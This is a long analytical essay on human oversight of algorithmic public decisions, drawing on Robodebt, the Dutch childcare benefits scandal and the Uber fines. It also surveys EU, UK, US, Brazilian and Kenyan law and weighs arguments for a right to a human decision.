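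Reviewing every case would not necessarily solve this. The reviewer from the earlier worked example, who overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, would correct 600 errors during a fault but introduce 100 when there is no fault. Because there is no fault 19 times out of 20, the reviewer would add 65 errors on average. The reviewer is much more useful for detecting faults. In the first 50 cases, a fault would produce about 30 overrides instead of five. If the agency reviewed only those 50 cases, and handed the rest to its staff whenever overrides were that common, it would avoid about 42 errors on average.

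Real faults are rarely so obvious. A fault that affects one family in 1,000 would probably not appear in a sample of 50, but a caseworker who meets that family might notice it. Staff can also share a mistake, because they have the same training and follow the same instructions. Review protects against shared mistakes only if the reviewers have other evidence and someone acts on what they find.

### Robodebt

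Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes the evidence, the reviewers and the response together. Centrelink, which pays social security benefits, had long looked for people who had earned more than they declared. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), a compliance officer used to handle every investigation. In July 2016 Centrelink launched an online system that compared the earnings on a person's benefit record with the income employers had reported to the tax office, and raised debts where the two did not match.

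The tax office's figures covered long periods, usually a year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The system therefore divided a year's income by 26. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and received benefits for the other six, correctly declaring no income. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and therefore to owe money.

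The Robodebt scheme's averaging was a simple calculation that used no machine learning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), the main official account, states in its summary that averaging, as Centrelink used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices.

Staff had almost no part in the automated phase. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* records a Senate inquiry's finding that the department had largely shifted checking to the recipients. They had to find old payslips to disprove the average. People who contacted Centrelink told another Senate committee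 that staff could not explain how the debt had arisen.

A compliance officer who still had the old duties would have stopped many of these debts. The Ombudsman noted that the debt formula was the same but used different information. An officer who obtained payslips from an employer would have seen which fortnights the person had worked. The same Senate inquiry recommended that specialist officers reassess every averaged debt using accurate data from employers, according to Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*.

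The power to override would have been much less useful without those payslips. A reviewer who saw only the average, and was instructed to treat it as proof of income, would have had no reason to reject the debt. Services Australia records that the programme began in early 2015 with a manual process, more than a year before the online system. Proper checks would also have been expensive for a scheme that was supposed to save money. Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that the volume later exceeded 20,000 notices a week. If each took an hour to check, the work would occupy more than 500 full-time staff.

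The main fault was therefore in the policy. In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The Law Society Journal reports that there is no evidence the department passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme.

Later corrections of individual cases did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued until 2019, even though a tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging when people appealed. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce the averaged debts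 to zero.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who reads the main message of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme as "There should have been a human in the loop." The commission blamed the removal of people for much of the harm, but none of its 57 recommendations requires a person to approve each automated decision. It asked for a clear route to review, published rules that outside experts can examine, and a body to audit automated systems. It also wanted new proposals to state whether they need a change in the law, managers to respond to feedback from frontline staff, and the agency to tell senior officials about important tribunal rulings. These measures would give the agency a way to notice when many cases share the same fault.

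### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed individual cases, but this did not prevent harm to applicants. During the 2010s the tax authority's benefits office used a model to score childcare allowance applications by their risk of error or fraud. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found its use unlawful and discriminatory. Officials examined the applications the model selected by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they did not learn why the model had selected a case.

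The officials could therefore intervene, at least formally, but their next actions caused most of the damage. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the office often demanded back the whole year's allowance, even when the missing amount was small. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Many of these families had come to the office's attention without the model, when fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to all the parents who used it.

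A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The country's highest administrative court had accepted the all-or-nothing demands for years, until October 2019. A lawyer inside the benefits office warned in 2017 that the office had treated a group of parents unlawfully, but her managers did not act on her advice.

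An official who overrode the model would have spared a family the check, which matters because the model singled out foreigners. But an official who checked a family under the office's rules would still have ruined them over a missing receipt. Because everyone applied the same rule, those decisions were as closely related as the outputs of a faulty program.

### Where discretion helped

The Swedish and Colorado results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Rambjer compared caseworkers' decisions with those of an algorithm acting alone, while Grimon and Mills compared staff who had a score with staff who did not. The Swedish caseworkers may also have decided better with the algorithm than they would have without it, and the Colorado teams did not clearly beat the simulated rule.

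The kind of private information caseworkers have probably matters too. Hotline staff knew of a recent allegation that was not available to the algorithm and bore directly on whether to investigate. Swedish caseworkers had an interview, which sometimes revealed a fact as useful as a signed job contract but often left them guessing how much a course would help. Their discretion seems to have done harm when they relied on that guess, but not when they acted on a fact such as the contract.

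The decision process may also have helped, though the evidence is thin. The Colorado teams had to agree unanimously and saw a score showing how high the predicted risk was. Swedish caseworkers decided alone and saw only the recommended category, which didn't show whether a case was borderline. Grimon and Mills could not detect a clear difference in children's health between larger and smaller teams, and neither study compared showing a numerical score with showing only a recommended category.

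In the two benefits scandals, the limits on what staff could do mattered more than their judgment. Centrelink's officers could have prevented wrong debts if they had still been required to collect payslips and given time to do it. Dutch officials would have needed the authority to make a repayment proportionate to what a parent had failed to prove, but until 2019 both their office and the courts held that the law did not allow this.

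## Laws that protect human intervention

An official's freedom to change an algorithm's output depends partly on the law. Most relevant laws take one of three forms. Some limit solely automated decisions, so an organisation must either involve a person or meet certain conditions. Some give reviewers a standing power to override the algorithm. Others let the person affected ask for a human review after the decision.

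### Europe's limit on solely automated decisions

The earliest law protecting human intervention dates from January 1978, when France barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*. A 1995 European directive extended the idea to other decisions. Since May 2018 the rule has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which binds public agencies as well as companies.

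Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them "similarly significantly". Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. European data protection authorities read this right as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the law even if nobody objects to the decision.

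There are three exceptions. An organisation may decide by machine alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least provide human intervention to anyone who requests it, and let people give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

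Public agencies will usually need the exception for decisions authorised by law. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, and under the GDPR's preamble these should include human intervention. A parliament could therefore let a benefits agency decide claims by algorithm and have officials re-examine only the disputed ones. Without such a law, the agency generally has to involve a person in every significant decision, even if that person makes the decisions less accurate.

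Article 22 doesn't apply once a person plays a meaningful part in the decision. The Swedish caseworkers met jobseekers and decided each case themselves, so their decisions probably fall outside it. Many of the decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal probably do too, because officials examined the selected applications by hand.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus. The new text would list when an organisation may decide by automated means alone, instead of stating an individual right. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the proposal would also make clear that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. This would mainly widen the contract exception. The proposal replaces only the first two paragraphs of the article,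 so people would keep the right to obtain human intervention after an automated decision.

The proposal was not yet law in October 2026, when Rijo still described Article 22 in its original form. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which covers the same article, went to member states' officials for discussion in February.

### The EU AI Act and the power to override

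The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to granting a standing override power. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act's high-risk category includes many systems used to assess eligibility for public benefits, select job applicants or support the police.

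Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article requires a person to approve every output, so a system that normally decides alone can comply if someone is able to step in.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for the police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The face recognition study discussed earlier suggests that requiring two confirmations might stop more false matches but also lose more true ones. If two of its untrained reviewers judged independently at the strictest security setting and both had to confirm a match, they would reject 96% of false matches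 and 69% of true ones, compared with about 80% and 44% for one reviewer. Losing more true matches may be reasonable to avoid wrongful arrests, and the trained reviewers the Act requires might do better.

Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. The duty concerns awareness, so an agency could meet it with a training course that had no effect on how often staff accepted wrong outputs. The article does not mention the opposite error, rejecting correct outputs, which was the larger problem in all four clinical datasets where the machine was stronger. Training that warns staff only about trusting the machine too much could make their decisions worse.

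These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that amendments postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into products as safety components. The stated purpose was to allow time for the necessary technical standards and support. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026, and the final law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

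Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain "the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also applies when a human took the decision.

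An explanation could make a later review more useful, although it does not change the outcome itself. A jobseeker who learns that the system counted them as having no recent work can produce a contract that the agency never saw. This gives the reviewer a broken-leg case, in which a person knows an important fact that the algorithm lacked.

### The United Kingdom's move towards review on request

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22, the rule on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now generally take significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits where sensitive data is involved. Under Article 22C, they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

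The official text, *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations stating that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), give ministers the same power and apply a similar test when an authority reconsiders a decision.

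Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, points out that human review therefore has two functions. It can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it is one of the safeguards the law requires when a decision does. A council does not owe people the Article 22C safeguards if an officer meaningfully considers every case, but if it automates the decisions, it must provide an officer for anyone who asks. Where officers' overrides lower accuracy, automating decisions and offering human review on request may serve residents better, and UK data protection law usually allows a council to do this.

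Some details remain unsettled. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), consulted on draft guidance on automated decision-making between 31 March and 29 May. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the draft excludes systems that only apply rules a human has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. This could matter for public services, where a simple formula can do great harm. Robodebt's averaging was also a fixed rule that people had chosen, and a debt notice affects someone far more than a declined card.

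In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers, called for tougher UK GDPR rules on automated decisions and stated that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not sufficient (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Such independence does not guarantee accuracy, since the radiologists in the knee study formed their own view first and still overrode the machine too often.

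*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee also wants organisations to disclose when they use AI in decisions with significant effects. People cannot ask for a review of an automated decision if they do not know it was automated. The recommendations do not bind the government, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline for a response passed without any commitments.

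### American states, Brazil and Kenya

California's privacy agency finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and the main duties start on 1 January 2027. The rules bind businesses rather than public agencies, and they cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

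For significant decisions, a business must generally let consumers opt out of the technology, unless it lets them appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the result. As with other forms of review on request, the machine's undisputed decisions then stand. Some hiring and admission decisions are also exempt from the opt-out if the technology works for its purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully, regardless of how well a human would make them.

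California legislators have also tried to limit automated decisions about workers. SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A later bill, SB 947, has a similar aim.

Colorado's 2024 AI law let consumers appeal against an adverse decision and required the appeal to allow for human review, with the unusual qualification "if technically feasible". Organisations did not have to offer an appeal if it was against the consumer's interests, for example because delay might endanger the consumer's life. Colorado's legislature reopened the law before it took effect, so the 2024 wording shows how a right to human review can be qualified but may not reflect what organisations must do now.

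Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, but it does not require a person to carry out the review. The original 2018 text specified a review "by a natural person". The government removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, arguing that it would harm start-ups and the supply of credit.

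If an organisation answers such a request by running the same program on the same data, it will usually repeat the error. A different program with new evidence might correct it, perhaps more often than a tired official would. Brazil's rule allows either kind of review. The stated reasons for the veto concerned business and credit, not the accuracy of human reviewers. Kenya's regulator took the opposite approach in 2026, according to PPC Land, and required a way to contest decisions with a human who has the authority to reverse them.

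### How regulators test meaningful involvement

Many of these laws depend on whether a person's involvement is meaningful. The European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that it must not be a "token review". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, explains that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a machine's profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

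The Dutch regulator's guidance is more detailed. Under a March 2025 draft, reviewers must have authority to overrule the algorithm and must do so when necessary, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. The draft warns that a reviewer with formal authority may still meet obstacles in practice. The final guidance, published that July, requires reviewers to look beyond the algorithm's inputs and also covers their knowledge of AI, interface design and the timing of the review, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

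The draft *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a civil servant who assessed a family's finances by talking to them at home, until an online form replaced the visit. It advises letting the assessor tailor the approach when a situation is too complex for the form. A reviewer who sees only the form has little of the kind of private information that helped child protection staff correct wrong scores.

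In the best-known recent case, the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026, the second-largest fine under the GDPR. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended accounts when it detected possible fraud, for example because a driver seemed to have taken a detour to increase the fare. The regulator also found that the software sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. The effect was significant because these drivers could no longer earn money through Uber.

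The French regulator, CNIL, which worked with the Dutch one, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's deactivations of drivers' accounts were automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, the Dutch regulator's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at them before the accounts were blocked. The chance to complain afterwards was therefore not enough. Neither regulator's account of the decision depends on whether the fraud warnings were accurate, so a system that was right 99% of the time would have raised the same legal problem. The fine also covered Uber's failure to inform drivers properly about the automated decisions.

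Uber has appealed. The company told Reuters that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud.

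The regulator could apply the test fairly easily when it issued the fine, because it found no human involvement at all. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already decided a harder case in April 2023, in which Uber argued that people reviewed its decisions to dismiss drivers. The court found that these reviews were only a symbolic act, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports. So Uber could not have met the legal standard merely by having an employee confirm each suspension. To judge a suspected detour properly, a reviewer would need to see the route, consider other explanations such as a closed road, and be able to keep the account open.

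Courts can also treat an algorithm's output as the decision, even when a person formally decides. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score from SCHUFA, a German company that supplies scores to banks, can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a public agency that buys a risk score and nearly always follows it.

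Frequent agreement is still weak evidence that a review is a formality. If a machine errs 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it in 99% of cases. The reviewer from the earlier worked example would override the machine about ten times as often as the perfect reviewer, nearly always wrongly, but would look more independent in the agency's records. If regulators treated a low override rate as a sign of rubber-stamping, agencies would have a reason to encourage needless overrides.

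A better test would measure what reviewers do when the machine is known to be wrong. The Dutch draft is compatible with such a test because it calls for reviewers to use their authority when necessary, rather than at some minimum rate.

Some organisations fail even the basic test without realising it. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

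From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into categories. Advisers could officially override it, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from doing so effectively, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. More time and clearer guidelines would have made the advisers' involvement more meaningful in the legal sense. The legal test does not cover whether these changes would also have made the classifications more accurate.

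### Evidence that the human helps

None of the main rules requires organisations to show that human involvement improves their decisions. The rules differ in how far they allow organisations to limit overrides.

| Rule | Must the organisation show that the human improves decisions? | Can it limit overrides? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Yes, if an exception applies; it can then offer human review only on request |
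| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | Only partly, because overseers must be able to override the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The article concerns explanations and does not affect overrides |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No | Yes, by automating decisions and offering human review on request, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
| California privacy rules | No | Yes, by offering an appeal to a human in place of an opt-out |
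| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | No | Yes, since it required human review only on appeal |
| Brazil's data protection law | No | Yes, since it does not require a human reviewer |

The imbalance is clearest in the AI Act. Article 15 requires developers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, so an agency should know something about its error rate, but no comparable requirement covers the people who oversee it. For many of these systems, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights, but they only have to describe the human oversight, not measure its results. In a 2022 review of 41 oversight policies, cited by Crick, Ben Green argues that such policies often assume abilities that people do not reliably have.

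The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests recording how often staff detect errors and override the system, measuring how oversight affects the quality of decisions, and periodically testing staff without the system's support. An institution that did all this could compare the human alone, the machine alone and the team. But the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, so institutions can legally ignore it.

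The checklist recommends inserting artificial anomalies to see whether staff notice them. Like the grading experiment with Greek teachers, this provides only half of the necessary evidence, because it measures how staff respond to wrong outputs but not to correct ones. An institution could test both by mixing the anomalies with ordinary cases whose correct answers it already knows. The checklist also advises analysing a sample of all decisions, for example 10%. This would help because a record of overrides alone leaves out the errors that staff accepted.

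The checklist also describes a way to limit overrides without abolishing them. When a reviewer disagrees with a system's high-confidence output, a formal procedure should settle the disagreement, if necessary by referring it to senior managers. The Swedish employment service and Allegheny County already required approval for some overrides.

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies how demanding the procedure for overriding an algorithm may be. Asking staff for written reasons or a second opinion seems compatible with both laws, since someone still has the authority to change the result. The AI Act also leaves organisations free to decide how to staff and resource oversight. A ban on overrides would be much harder to defend under Article 14 of the AI Act. Under the GDPR, a ban would probably make an agency's decisions solely automated, so the agency would need an exception.

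An override procedure can also be so slow that it effectively bans overrides. If an official has 20 cases to finish by the evening and each override takes an hour to justify, accepting the machine's output may be the only practical choice. The agency's decisions might then be more accurate on average, because staff make fewer harmful overrides, but the agency might fail the legal test because staff can no longer change a decision in practice.

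## Arguments and public attitudes on a right to a human decision

The law protects human intervention without requiring it to improve decisions, so defenders of this protection need a reason that holds even when the machine is more accurate. The usual reason is that people catch errors machines miss, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect this argument to weaken as technology improves.

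A hypothetical disability benefit shows the loss of accuracy that any other reason for a right to a human decision has to outweigh. In this example, a machine decides 97% of claims correctly and officials 88%. Half of the 10,000 claimants qualify. Each decision-maker is as accurate with claimants who qualify as with those who do not.

| | Machine decides | Officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified claimants refused | 150 | 600 |
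| Unqualified claimants paid | 150 | 600 |

If officials decide, 450 more qualified people go without the benefit. One of the claimants is a woman with multiple sclerosis whose fatigue varies from day to day. Four main arguments support giving her a human decision anyway.

### A hearing before someone who can respond

The oldest argument for a right to a human decision is that the person affected should be able to put their case to someone who can respond to it. Each of the argument's three premises faces a serious objection.

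1. *People should have a say in important decisions about them, even if it does not change the result.* Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, quote the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks law respects people by treating them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, replies that a hearing can also be humiliating. A rushed official may sum the claimant up in minutes or simply dislike her, and she may not want to describe her symptoms to a powerful stranger.

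2. *A say is worth little unless the listener can change the decision.* But a listener who can change a wrong decision can also change a right one, so the cost in accuracy returns. Huq adds that the law often fixes in advance which facts count. If the benefit depends only on how far she can walk, nothing else she tells the official is relevant.

3. *Only a human can listen in this way.* This was easier to believe when most algorithms took a fixed set of numbers. A language model can now take down her account, ask questions about it and revise its answer. A defender can reply that the model does not really understand her, or that a hearing is a relationship between people. Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener is little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share.

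The argument is a good one for a hearing but a weaker one for a human decision. An official could listen to the claimant, add what she said to her file and have the machine decide again. A person would then have heard her, and what she said could change the result. This compromise fails if she wants the listener to judge her case, or if the machine cannot use what she said.

### Individual justice

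Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends the related idea of individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can do this. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms draw their authority from facts about populations, while courts have traditionally examined the individual. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision. For example, a form may have a space for how many metres a claimant can walk but none for how she feels the next day.

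The argument's first assumption is that the claimant's case should be decided on its own merits alone. Taken strictly, this conflicts with treating like cases alike, a tension Binns acknowledges. If a neighbour with the same symptoms receives the benefit, the claimant will think the comparison matters a great deal.

It also assumes that a machine cannot assess her as an individual. Huq answers that an algorithm can use whatever relevant information is reasonably available, including her own medical records. Officials also generalise. For example, a doctor who knows how multiple sclerosis causes fatigue has usually learned this from other patients.

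Huq takes a narrower version of the argument more seriously. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walking past looks at it and judges that it is blue. The owner's guess may be quite reliable, but it would have been the same whatever the screen showed. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the friend has reason to get an eye test, while the owner has no cause for concern.

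A machine that refuses the claimant because 97% of people with similar records can work is like the laptop's owner, since it would have refused her whether or not she could work. If it refuses her because a recent medical examination found no impairment, it is more like the friend. This gives her a reason to object to some kinds of evidence but not to machines in particular, since an official can also rely on a generalisation and a machine can use examination results. Huq also thinks the distinction matters mainly for blame and deterrence, which would make it more important if the agency accused her of fraud than if it assessed her needs.

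Finally, the argument depends on officials giving her individual attention, and an official with 20 claims to finish may not. Binns warns that agencies may apply human judgment unevenly, which itself creates inequality. If only claimants who complain receive a careful human assessment, individual justice goes to people with the confidence and energy to complain, and severe fatigue makes complaining harder.

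### Judgment by someone who could stand in her place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their argument on equality between citizens. Their principle, which they call *role-reversibility*, is that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants. By this standard, machines should not serve as judges until they can also be defendants.

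In the disability case, their argument runs as follows.

1. *Whoever decides the claim should be someone who could one day have to make such a claim.* Disability suits this premise unusually well, because any official can become disabled. It works less well elsewhere. An official who decides asylum claims will almost certainly never seek asylum in the same country, yet few people conclude that officials have no right to decide them.

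2. *That vulnerability makes the decision an act of self-rule.* Brennan-Marquez and Henderson describe the judge's attitude as "there but for the grace of god". Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that a system with AI judges might reach those ends by other means. For example, the legislators who set the rules for disability benefit could need it themselves, which gives them a reason to make the rules humane.

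3. *A machine can never be in the claimant's position.* This is true, but it is unclear how much accuracy it justifies giving up. An official who imagines being disabled might well prefer the machine, which would wrongly refuse 3% of qualified people instead of 12%. Putting oneself in the claimant's place can therefore count in favour of automation.

In a later article, Brennan-Marquez and a co-author connect role-reversibility with mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* makes a similar case for conscience, the ability to see that a "mechanically correct" result is unacceptable and look for a lawful way to avoid it, but concedes that conscience rarely matters.

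Huq objects that nobody has a right to mercy, because mercy is by definition something an official may withhold. An act of mercy also counts as an error in accuracy figures like the 88%. How much this matters depends on how much room the law leaves for mercy. Dutch law, as the courts then read it, left the childcare benefits officials no such room.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The accountability argument starts from the claim that when the state refuses someone an income, a person should have to answer for it. Few people would disagree, but that person need not be the official who handled the case. The head of the agency chose the algorithm and can have its errors investigated, while the official can answer only for the one claim.

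A defender then has to say why the official should be the one to answer for the decision. One reason is that an official can explain it and suffer consequences for it, while a machine cannot suffer. Huq doubts that the human explanation is always better. People cannot see into each other's minds, and the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. An algorithm's designers have reasons for the data and aims they choose, and because they build those choices into the program beforehand, nobody can easily adjust them later to suit a particular result.

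The last step in the argument is that officials cannot fairly answer for decisions they had no power to change. That seems right, but officials with both power and blame may start to protect themselves. The bail judges may have done this when they followed more recommendations to detain before an election. Claimants are also at risk. According to Crick's summary, Green (2021) warns in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight can give false reassurance about a flawed system. If an official signs a hundred outputs a day, the agency can blame the official for the machine's errors.

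Crick cites Crootof and colleagues, who distinguish several jobs a human may have in such a system, including correcting errors, justifying decisions and taking responsibility. Someone can do one of these without the others. A named official who must explain why the claimant was refused, and can reopen her case if the explanation is unsound, would give her someone to hold responsible. The official would not have to decide all 10,000 claims.

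### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to a human decision. He reasons that such a right must mean a human judges the case after the machine has classified the person, because people are already involved earlier, in designing every algorithm and choosing its data. Huq argues that such review often does more harm than good.

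Huq has to answer the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling but argues that it does not establish a general right to a human decision, for three main reasons.

The law does not promise anyone a correct result. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means accepting some wrongful convictions. Huq therefore thinks it matters more whether the system that judged Taylor was flawed than whether it made a mistake about her.

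Another objection is that people whom the machine correctly refused can also appeal. Huq calls them "Elizabeth Taylors", and the reviewer cannot easily tell them from the Catherines, whom the machine wrongly refused. Wealth and education may also be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. The Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* makes the same point with the example of wealthy parents who object to grades their children deserved and persuade fallible humans to raise them.

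In the disability figures, the machine refuses 5,000 people, 150 of them wrongly. If all 5,000 ask for a review, and officials are right 88% of the time whatever the machine decided, the officials will correct 132 wrong refusals but overturn 582 right ones, raising total errors from 300 to 750. Reviews would reduce errors only if wrongly refused people were more than 4.4 times as likely to ask for one as rightly refused people.

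However, the same reviews would cut the number of qualified people left without the benefit from 150 to 18. If refusing a disabled person is more than 4.4 times as bad as paying someone who does not qualify, the reviews do more good than harm even if everyone asks for one. Criminal courts accept a similar trade-off when they let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Huq is right that wrongly granted appeals do harm, but someone who thinks wrong refusals are much worse can accept that harm.

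His third reason is that correcting individual cases may delay fixing the system. If appeals keep revealing facts that the machine lacks, Huq would rather improve its data, so that people who never appeal benefit too. That works for common gaps but not for broken-leg facts. An audit can also show that the machine wrongly refuses 3% of qualified people without showing which ones, whereas a claimant often knows that her file is wrong.

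Huq tentatively proposes a *right to a well-calibrated machine decision* instead of a right to a human decision. He uses "calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. At a minimum, the machine must not depend on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of performance in its field. Huq also wants it to respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves much of the detail for later work. Regulators and courts could enforce the right by testing the system as a whole. A commentator in The Regulatory Review (*A Right to a Better Decision*) reads this as support for better decisions, whether from humans or machines.

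Huq himself limits his argument, and would not use machines where there is too little data, where nobody can measure the thing that matters, or where the decision involves a moral judgment. By these criteria, a machine may be suitable for deciding whether someone can walk 50 metres, but may not be for deciding whether it is reasonable to expect her to work despite the pain. Many benefit decisions involve both kinds of question.

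### People whom human errors harm

The 450 additional people whom officials would wrongly refuse have as much at stake as Catherine Taylor. Nobody can identify them, because each refusal looks like an ordinary decision and nobody sees what the machine would have decided. The public therefore tends to notice people harmed by machines more readily. If the woman with multiple sclerosis has a claim to respect, so does a person who loses the benefit because a tired official misread a medical report.

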